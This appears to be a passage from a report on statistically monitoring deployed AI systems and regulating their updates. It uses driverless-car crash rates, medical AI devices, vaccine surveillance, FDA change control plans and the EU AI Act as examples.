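
Each week of delay allows four extra events, so the right alarm level depends on what those events are and what happens after an alarm. A false alarm every nine weeks is acceptable if an engineer only has to read the logs, but even one a year may be too many if each alarm takes the fleet off the road. A regulator can set two levels, a low one for asking questions and a much higher one for restricting service.

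Most alarms may be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 20 weeks out of 1,000 follow a bad update. An alarm that goes off at nine events will go off in about 8 of those weeks and in about 21 of the 980 normal ones, so only about 28% of the alarms are real.

Engineers can also cut false alarms by requiring several detectors to agree. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) tested this on the software behind a parking service, using three detectors that compared recent data with older data. After an update, all three had to detect a change before the system recommended retraining, which took about 10 minutes. The change was easy to detect because the processor load had gone from steady to swinging between zero and nearly full. A small decline might trigger only one detector, in which case the system would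 not recommend retraining.

### The cumulative sum

The alarm at nine events is based only on the current week's count. If the fleet had 8, 7, 6 and 8 events in four successive weeks, the alarm would never go off. Yet those counts total 29, and a fleet that averages four events a week has only about a 0.2% chance of 29 or more in four weeks.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from week to week:

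S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x ln(r1/r0) − (r1 − r0))

Here x is this week's count, r0 is the normal rate and r1 is the raised rate that the regulator wants to catch. The amount added each week is the logarithm of the ratio of the count's probability at the raised rate to its probability at the normal rate. For Poisson counts, that ratio is (r1/r0)^x × e^(−(r1−r0)), and its logarithm is the expression in the formula.

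For this fleet, r0 is 4 and r1 is 8, so the weekly addition is 0.693x − 4. Six or more events in a week raise the sum, and five or fewer lower it, but never below zero. Without that limit, a year of good weeks would push the sum so low that it would hide the start of a decline. In the example below, the company installs the bad update after week 3 and the alarm level is 3.

| Week | Events | Evidence added | Sum |
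|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1.92 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +1.55 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 7 | +0.85 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.16 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 8 | +1.55 | 4.10 (alarm) |

At eight events a week, the sum grows by an average of 1.55 a week, so its expected value reaches the alarm level of 3 in about two weeks. The actual average wait is closer to three weeks, partly because the regulator updates the sum only at the end of each week and it usually overshoots the level. False alarms occur about once every two years. An alarm triggered by ten or more events in a single week would produce about as few false alarms but take an average of three and a half weeks to catch the doubling.

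That gain is modest, but the method helps more with smaller changes that last. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compared an elaborate version of the cumulative sum with a single-observation alarm on escalator maintenance records. The cumulative sum reached its alarm threshold by the 16th observation, while the single-observation alarm never detected the change, even at a lenient setting.

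The regulator has to choose r1 before it knows what has gone wrong. If the update raised the rate to only six events a week, a sum designed to detect a doubling to eight would gain just 0.16 in an average week, and its expected value would take 19 weeks to reach 3. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warns that a wrong guess can cause both false alerts and long delays, and proposes a chart that estimates the increase from the data. Gomon tried the chart on a Dutch register of joint replacements.

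An alarm also doesn't identify its cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to newborns with low Apgar scores, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. One hospital had 27 such births in a year, ten more than its usual rate predicted, and the chart raised alarms. The study recommends first checking whether the data are accurate, since a change in record-keeping can look like a change in care.

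### Why deaths are too rare to count

Suppose the regulator applies the same method to an event 200 times rarer, such as a death. The fleet normally has 0.02 deaths a week, or about one a year, and the update doubles this rate. The sum then grows by an average of only 0.0077 a week, so its expected value takes about 390 weeks, or seven and a half years, to reach 3. By then the fleet would have had about 16 deaths instead of 8, and the company would have replaced the software many times.

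A regulator therefore can't judge an update by the number of deaths. It has to investigate each death individually, as accident investigators do, and track the trend through more common events that predict deaths. A fleet 200 times larger would produce the same evidence in two weeks, but a fault in it would also kill 200 times as many people a week.

### Thousands of alarms at once

A regulator that watches many companies and many kinds of event will get false alarms nearly all the time. In England, for example, Imperial College London has run cumulative sums on hospital deaths since 2007, with a separate chart for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each of about 135 hospital trusts. Each chart compares the deaths with the number predicted from patients' ages, illnesses and other risks. When a chart crosses its alarm level, Imperial reviews it, usually writes to the hospital, and tells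 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England.

Imperial set the level high enough that each chart has only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. But 122 charts at each of 135 trusts make 16,470 charts, which should give about 16 false alarms a year. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) counted 255 alerts from 2011 to 2013 and estimated that chance alone could explain 49 of them, or 19%.

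Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, examined 154 alerts that the regulator had pursued. The hospitals found care that they could improve in 69% of these cases, and thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes in 25%. Half involved errors in how staff had coded the records. The 69% calls for some caution, because a typical review covered 24 patients, and a review of that size at a hospital without an alert might also find something to improve. The system was also slow, with the letter going out a median of 15 weeks after the chart crossed its level.

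Deaths fell sharply after the alerts, but much of the fall came before hospitals could act on them. In the three months up to an alert, the average hospital had 3.77 deaths a month in the group concerned, and in the next three months it had 2.49, but the letters took about three months to arrive. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some hospitals had already spotted the problem themselves. Another explanation is regression to the mean. Alarms go off when bad luck has pushed a count up, and the luck usually doesn't last. For the same reason, a taxi company that changes its software after a terrible week will probably do better the next week, even if the change did nothing. A fair check compares the new rate with the long-run rate from before the trouble began.

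### How a changing mix hides a decline

Dividing events by miles corrects for a growing fleet, but it doesn't correct for a change in where the fleet drives. In this example, the software gets worse everywhere and the overall rate improves:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| City events per million miles | 4 | 6 |
| Motorway events per million miles | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of miles on motorways | 50% | 90% |
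| Overall events per million miles | 2.5 | 1.95 |

Both kinds of driving have become 50% more dangerous, but the overall rate has fallen by 22% because the company has moved most of its driving to motorways, where events are rarer. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. No alarm on the overall rate would detect the decline in safety.

The regulator can avoid this error by comparing city driving with city driving and motorway driving with motorway driving. If it wants a single number, it can apply the new rates to the old mix of roads, which gives 3.75 events per million miles, 50% above the original 2.5. Both methods require the company to report its miles by type of road, not just in total. Time of day, weather and district can matter in the same way, but splitting the miles into smaller groups leaves too few events in each to detect a change. Conversely, a company that expands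 from quiet suburbs into a busy city centre may show a rising rate even though its software has not got worse.

The events and the miles must also come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) took autonomous-vehicle incidents from a public database and divided them by the miles that companies had reported in California. As the study acknowledges, the incidents came from several places, not just California. Raw counts rose slightly and the rate per mile fell slightly, and chance could easily explain both trends. The average rate, 1.67 incidents per million miles over 23.4 million miles, implies only about 39 incidents in four years, so the study was unlikely to detect a change unless it was very large.

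### Comparison with human drivers

A fleet's crash rate can be steady but still too high. To judge that, regulators usually compare it with the rate for human drivers. Waymo has by far the most driverless miles to compare. The safety figures it publishes online cover 271.3 million of them, driven up to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. Both analyses leave out motorways.

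| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis: Waymo / humans | IIHS analysis: Waymo / humans |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 0.67 / 3.77 (82% lower) | 0.28 / 1.49 (81% lower) |
| The same, San Francisco only | 0.67 / 6.71 (90% lower) | 0.31 / 1.27 (76% lower) |
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | not shown | 1.28 / 4.06 (68% lower) |

The two overall reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, are nearly identical, but the methods behind them differ. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS figure.

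Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes to allow for those that people don't report. According to Waymo, US government research estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. If so, the true number is 47% higher than the police number. Without the adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

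Location probably explains much of the rest. Waymo weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, while the IIHS study uses the whole urban area. Waymo's method is better for judging whether its cars are safer than the human drivers around them, but it makes the benchmark depend on a model of how risk varies across a city.

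Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting by removing minor driverless crashes instead of adding human ones. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The 95% confidence interval puts Waymo's rate 60 to 75% below the human rate, but that range accounts only for chance, not for doubtful judgements about which crashes to keep. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and about equal in Austin, where the estimate is based on just two crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain the small gap in San Francisco.

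Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can make driverless cars look more dangerous than human-driven ones when they aren't. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed cars. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, its fleet has had one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car's rate of crashes per mile is twice as high, although it and the two human-driven cars each crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo and the IIHS team both avoid this mistake by counting crashed vehicles.

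Empty cars make injury figures harder to interpret because fewer people are there to be hurt. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of reportable crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across companies. In one sample, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo says that its air bags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an inflated air bag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than with human drivers. This is good evidence that empty cars don't account for most of Waymo's advantage.

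The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It can therefore help show whether replacing today's drivers makes the streets safer, but not how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

#### Who supplies the numbers

Waymo's analysts choose the methods, and Waymo has an interest in the result. But the company publishes data that let others repeat the calculation, and an earlier version of the analysis appeared in a journal. That version, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. The IIHS team reached a similar conclusion using a different method, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions that companies had written.

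Jang found a sign that operators' crash descriptions can mislead. Jang used a language model to identify from the descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Jang attributes this to the way operators describe events.

Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Jang got round this by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Compared with human drivers, driverless cars had a smaller share of their crashes while turning across oncoming traffic, and a smaller share involving no other vehicle. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were about an eighth as likely to be the car behind as the car in front, whereas human-driven cars are equally likely to be either. This shows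 how driverless crashes differ from human ones, but not whether they are rarer, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would have the same mix.

Jang also shows that tows can be a misleading measure of severity. Analysts often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle was towed. In the federal data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Damage doesn't explain the difference, because automated cars are usually the ones hit, often while standing still. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted every tow, driverless cars seemed to have ten times the human share of serious reversing crashes, but no such crashes remained when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

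#### What the comparison can't detect

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of street. The evidence doesn't cover deaths, because Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It is also poorly suited to detecting a decline in safety, because Waymo combines results from all its software releases, which makes the averages more precise but can hide a bad update. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes over its first 10 million miles, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

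The independent work arrives too late to serve as a warning, since the IIHS data ended in December 2024 and the results appeared in July 2026. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month, place and type of operation, and that NHTSA code these crashes as it does in its other databases, so that researchers don't have to read every description.

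### When the right answer comes late

Errors in diagnostic software take longer to discover than crashes, and some are never discovered. If a program warns that a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop it. The correct warning then looks like a false one in the records.

In the earlier mammogram example, the share of cancers a program found fell from 90% to 85%, so it missed 30 more of the 600 cancers among 100,000 women. Analysts can look for such a decline in several ways and calculate how much each can detect.

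Regulators can see the program's outputs immediately, but a decline this small would not stand out in them. If the program normally flags 8% of scans, it flags 8,000 of the 100,000, and missing 30 more cancers reduces this to 7,970. Chance alone moves the figure by about 86 in either direction. Having experts re-read a random sample of 1,000 scans that the program passed as normal would not help either, because the sample would contain on average 0.65 missed cancers before the change and 0.98 after it.

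A third method is to compare the images themselves with older ones. This might quickly show that the new scanner produces darker pictures, but not whether the difference matters. This method also fails if the images stay the same but their meaning changes, for example because a new treatment leaves harmless marks that look like tumours.

The reliable method is to wait for confirmed diagnoses. Distinguishing a detection rate of 85% from one of 90% takes about 250 confirmed cancers, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year has about 60 cancers and would need four years. Twenty such hospitals together would collect enough cases in under three months, plus the time for missed cancers to appear. No single hospital could detect the problem in time, which is a strong reason for an authority or a shared register to combine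 results. The early signals are still useful because they show where to look while the diagnoses come in.

#### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Doctors at the University of Michigan's hospital had used a sepsis-warning model before COVID-19. They switched it off in April 2020 because it was raising too many false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This was drift in both senses, in the patients and in what a fever meant, and it happened without any change to the software.

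Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2021 study of 24 US hospitals. Alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, so alerts per patient roughly doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since many COVID-19 patients were critically ill. The count showed a change, but doctors still had to judge whether the alerts were helping. Because the change was large and everyone knew about the pandemic, the case gives little reason to expect hospitals to notice a slow decline.

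#### The FDA's questions

The FDA does not yet have a general method for this. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how they measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic. The agency asked for methods already working at scale, with replies due by 1 December 2025.

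The request asked, among other things, which data sources people use, how they combine expert review with automated monitoring, what triggers a closer look, and how they define a decline in performance. It also asked how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time. The request is explicitly not guidance, and it sets no alarm level and requires no monitoring.

For particular types of device, the FDA already goes further and requires a plan for managing performance after release. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024), a presentation by an FDA official, gives the example of Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours. In August 2026, the agency sought views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the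 agency has now contracted for a system to track AI devices in use.

### Vaccine surveillance as a working model

US health authorities already run a system that checks for rare harms while the data are still arriving. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health maintenance organisations set up in 1990, links vaccination records to later diagnoses. These records show how many people received a vaccine and how many fell ill, without relying on doctors to suspect the vaccine and file a report. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the method, the Datalink added "rapid cycle analysis" in 2005, which repeats the safety test as new records come in.

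Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If analysts test accumulating data 50 times, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, a safe vaccine has about a 32% chance of failing at least once. Sequential tests avoid this by fixing the total risk in advance and dividing it among the tests, a method statisticians call alpha spending. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that each test uses a share of that risk in proportion to how much of the planned information has arrived.

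The Datalink's usual method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It resembles the cumulative sum but doesn't require analysts to guess the size of the increase. If they expect E cases among vaccinated people and observe a larger number, x, the evidence is x ln(x/E) − (x − E). With 10 cases expected and 20 observed, this gives 20 × 0.693 − 10, or 3.9. The evidence triggers a signal if it crosses a limit that the analysts set before they began.

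Rapid cycle analysis linked a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox to more fever-related seizures than separate injections caused. Later research put the excess at about one seizure per 2,300 doses, and in 2008 the CDC's advisers stopped preferring the combined vaccine. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a sequential test, using data from about eight million insured people, that found the known harm for four of five drugs and raised no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied the method outside the United States, testing monthly data against the rates of illness expected without vaccination.

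Those expected rates can be unreliable. When the Datalink's developers tried their system on whooping cough vaccines, the results suggested that the older type caused fewer seizures than the newer one, contrary to earlier studies. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to a strong trend over time in recorded seizures, most likely because the health organisations had become better at collecting data. Better record-keeping can distort the comparison, just as a change in the share of motorway miles can. A signal therefore leads to checks and a more careful study before anyone concludes that the vaccine is at fault.

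Records also change after analysts have used them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume the data used in earlier tests stay fixed. Crash reports also break this assumption, because companies update them after learning of an injury.

To monitor driverless cars the way vaccines are monitored, a regulator would need mileage by place and road type, and injury records from police, hospitals or insurers to check the companies' own reports. The statistical methods would need little change. Software updates would be harder to handle, because a taxi fleet may receive one before the test on the old version has finished, whereas a vaccine stays much the same from one dose to the next.

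## How can an approval stay valid when the system keeps changing?

A regulator approves the version of a system that it has examined. When the maker releases new versions, the regulator has to decide which to review. Reviewing every update delays repairs, but if the regulator reviews none, the product can gradually change into one that nobody outside the company has examined.

In the earlier mammogram example, a change of scanners made a program miss 30 more cancers per 100,000 women. Suppose the maker has a corrected version ready, the hospitals using the program screen 400,000 women a year, and a review takes six months. During the review, the old version would miss 60 more cancers than the corrected one. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, reports that approval takes more than a year for some AI-enabled devices. But a correction can also cause new harm or fail, as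 when Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

The FDA normally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. By Carvalho's figures, makers of 1,678 devices in the strictest approval category had filed 53,315 supplements by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. (Carvalho prints 3,177 per device, apparently missing a decimal point.) Most of those devices contain no AI. Makers who retrain their software every few months could file far more.

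### The FDA's change control plans

A maker can avoid repeated reviews by asking the FDA to approve future changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The maker describes both in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews with the device.

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the main US law on food, drugs and devices. A change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission if the device keeps its intended use and remains safe and effective. The section applies to all devices, not just those with AI. Plans are optional, as officials stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers.

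The FDA published guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Both editions recommend the same three parts for a plan.

The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA's December 2024 text recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, or making the software work with another model of scanner. The maker should also say how often it expects to update the device, whether updates install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

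The **modification protocol** describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It should also commit the maker to recording every failed test and withholding any change that can't pass.

The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, a manufacturer might plan to make a program more sensitive and also to accept images from a cheaper scanner. Each change might be harmless alone, but together they could cause many false alarms.

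Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August edition includes a decision flowchart. In the December edition, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the work followed the protocol. If both are true, the maker documents the change and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply and usually require a new submission. A maker who departs from the plan without a new submission risks having the FDA seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

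The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one it replaces. Suppose a plan allowed the share of tumours a program detects to drop by up to 2 percentage points with each update. Five updates could lower it from 90% to 80% without failing a test. If the limit were instead 2 points below the original, any version that detected less than 88% would fail.

### A retrained X-ray classifier

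One of the FDA's examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves possible cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The FDA gives no figures for it, so the ones here are invented.

The plan lets the maker retrain the program each year on new X-rays, a tenth of them from children. The maker tests the retrained program on 600 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones, all from hospitals that supplied no training images.

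| Test | Pass mark | Approved version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes found | 95% confidence interval entirely above 85% | 510 of 600 (85%) | 546 of 600 (91%; interval about 88 to 93%) |
| Correct tubes wrongly flagged | no more than 10% | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 180 of 2,000 (9%) |
| Misplaced tubes found in children | no more than 5 points below the approved version | 51 of 60 (85%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |

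The retrained version is better overall but worse for children, so the maker records a failure and doesn't release it. Engineers then find that a sorting error removed most of the children's images from the training data. Because the plan didn't cause the failure, the FDA's guidance allows the maker to correct the error and test again. The second test should use fresh images, because if a company tries twenty versions on the same 600 X-rays, one may well pass by luck.

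The check on children can also give the wrong result because it uses only 60 cases. A version that still finds 85% of misplaced tubes in children has about an 11% chance of failing, and one that finds only 75% has about a 23% chance of passing. The maker could reduce both errors by collecting more cases, but that takes time when a problem is rare.

The corrected version passes and goes into use. At one hospital, the share of correctly placed tubes that it flags rises to 20%, because it mistakes the wires of that hospital's heart monitors for tubes. The plan requires the maker to restore the previous version wherever this figure exceeds 15% over 500 X-rays. Before restoring it, engineers run the hospital's recent images through the old version to confirm that it doesn't make the same mistake.

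Next, the maker uses the same images to train the program to spot collapsed lungs, which it does just as accurately. This change needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention it. The FDA's other examples show how narrow a plan can be:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it starts, an ability that appeared unexpectedly after retraining |
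| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more phones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

### An update to a lung disease program

Fibresolve, a program from IMVARIA, examines lung scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updated it under a plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses version 1 when those data are missing.

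Version 2 had to meet the same minimum standards as version 1, which were to find more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. It also could not be more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 with the disease, version 1 found 34 and version 2 found 37. Of the 217 without it, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. The versions disagreed about 10 patients, and these figures imply that version 2 was right about 8 of them. Version 2 therefore passed, though chance could explain its small advantage.

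The 10-point limit is generous for a program that finds 41% of cases, since a 10-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it now finds. Testing both versions on the same patients is a good way to detect differences between them, but because the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, it can't show how well either version works on today's patients and scanners.

### Why few devices have a plan

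Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, measured how often makers use these plans. They identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

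Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and conclude that the barriers remain "unidentified". Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main barrier, since makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans.

The FDA's guidance suggests some possible reasons why 751 devices have no plan. A maker has to predict its changes and design tests for them before the device reaches the market. Minor changes need no submission, so a maker that rarely updates its software gains little from a plan. The FDA can also authorise a device after the maker withdraws a deficient plan, so some of these devices may have started the review with one.

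The period studied also began almost two years before the FDA issued its final guidance, and use of these plans has grown since then. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025.

Hospitals can learn only part of what these plans contain. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans publicly reported all four of the following: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% used direct correspondence. A radiologist who read the instructions when the hospital bought the program may never look at them again. The radiology review found no public summary that specified how much drift would trigger retraining.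 The confidential plans may include this threshold, but hospitals can't check.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects whether the system meets those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

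Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 43* shows the text from before the Digital Omnibus amended it.

This exception resembles the FDA's plans but is looser. The article doesn't specify how detailed the description must be or mention pass marks. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as recruitment, the provider also does its own conformity assessment. A recruitment software company could therefore describe its future changes broadly and approve its own description, whereas the FDA reviews a plan before the maker can use it.

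CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that received input from Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition of substantial modification to software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the shop's personnel department starts using the software to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The department may then take on the legal duties of a provider.

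Other changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could make it less accurate for some demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's own settings, which would change who gets an interview without changing any code. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the product. Carvalho complains that the Act doesn't make clear what counts as substantial, and the Commission is preparing guidelines.

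An update to one product can also cause problems in another company's product. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another company's program uses that rating to set alarm levels on the ward. Suppose the first program rates 200 patients in 1,000 as high-risk. After a planned update, it becomes more accurate and rates only 150 as high-risk. The second company has changed nothing, but it designed its alarm levels for the old ratings, so the other 50 patients now get looser ones. Neither product has undergone a substantial modification, but ward staff may respond later than before when one of those 50 patients deteriorates.

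A similar problem arises when a medical product contains another company's general-purpose model. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that the model's developer may retrain it and so change how the medical product behaves, without the hospital doing anything.

#### Feedback loops

Under Article 15(4), the provider of a system that continues to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

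Suppose a mammogram program finds 540 of 600 cancers, and doctors follow up only the women it flags. The records then list the other 60 women as healthy, at least until they develop symptoms. If the program is trained on those records, it learns to classify tumours like theirs as normal. It may then miss more of them, while its measured accuracy stays high because the records contain the same mistakes. The provider can reduce this effect by waiting for later diagnoses before using the records, or by having doctors examine a random sample of the women the program classified as healthy.

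The rule refers to systems that continue to learn, but the same loop can arise when a company retrains a fixed model on the model's own past results, so regulators should look for it in both kinds of system.

### When is it still the same system?

When a maker retrains a program every month, an insurer or a court may need to know whether it is still the same program. Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar case, the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace one plank at a time until none of the original wood is left.

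Ferrario criticised the Act for lacking a test of whether two systems in use at the same time are the same, but thinks it implies that a single system remains the same over time until it undergoes a substantial modification. Ferrario proposes a more explicit criterion. To remain the same, a system must keep the same function and the same requirements for working properly, such as accuracy and fairness, and must meet those requirements to the same degree.

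In Ferrario's example, the provider of a program that sorts emergency patients retrains it overnight for about a month during an outbreak and adds new fairness rules. The provider insists that it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are right unless the provider specified these changes in advance.

This criterion makes the disagreement easier to examine, but taken literally it is too strict. A program that improved from 90% to 92% accuracy would count as a new system, so a useful fix could require a full reassessment. Ferrario also combines the requirements into a single score, which can hide a decline in one group. In the feeding tube example, a gain for adults could offset the loss for children.

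When a system changes, a regulator needs to know whether the evidence for the old version still supports the new one. That evidence may support some claims about the new version but not others. The regulator can check this without settling what makes two versions the same system.

### Vehicle software updates

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound process for managing updates. Before each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything the authority approved, such as the brakes or automated lane keeping. If not, it records the update and releases it. Otherwise, it must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The car must also be able to return to its previous software, or to a safe state, if the installation fails.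 This requirement does not protect against a correctly installed model that drives badly.

The effects of a change are much harder to determine when the software is a learned model. Engineers can often show that an update to the music player can't affect the brakes. But retraining a driving model can change many of its parameters at once, so a fix for how the car handles cargo bicycles may also change how it reacts to parcel lockers. Under a strict reading of the regulation, the company could have to go back to the authority almost every time it retrained the model.

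In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to a UN working group a way for regulators to avoid approving each model update again. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would set up an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use, and regulators would assess that system instead. The proposal is not yet a rule.

The Dutch proposal would let companies release repairs quickly, and a small authority could audit a company's process every few years more easily than it could examine a new model every week. But a careful company can still produce a bad model. The FDA's plans set pass marks for particular changes, whereas a management certificate mainly shows that the company has a sensible way of setting its own pass marks. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA piloted a related idea, assessing software companies as well as their products, and concluded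 that it would need new legal powers to adopt the approach. The Dutch proposal would be stronger if a company could lose its certificate when its cars performed badly on the road.

### Systems that learn in flight

Aviation authorities have so far prepared mostly to approve systems that do not learn during flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning only if training is complete and the model is frozen before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which change in use, and deals with the learned ones first. A manufacturer may still retrain a model on the ground, but the new version has to go through the usual procedure for design changes.

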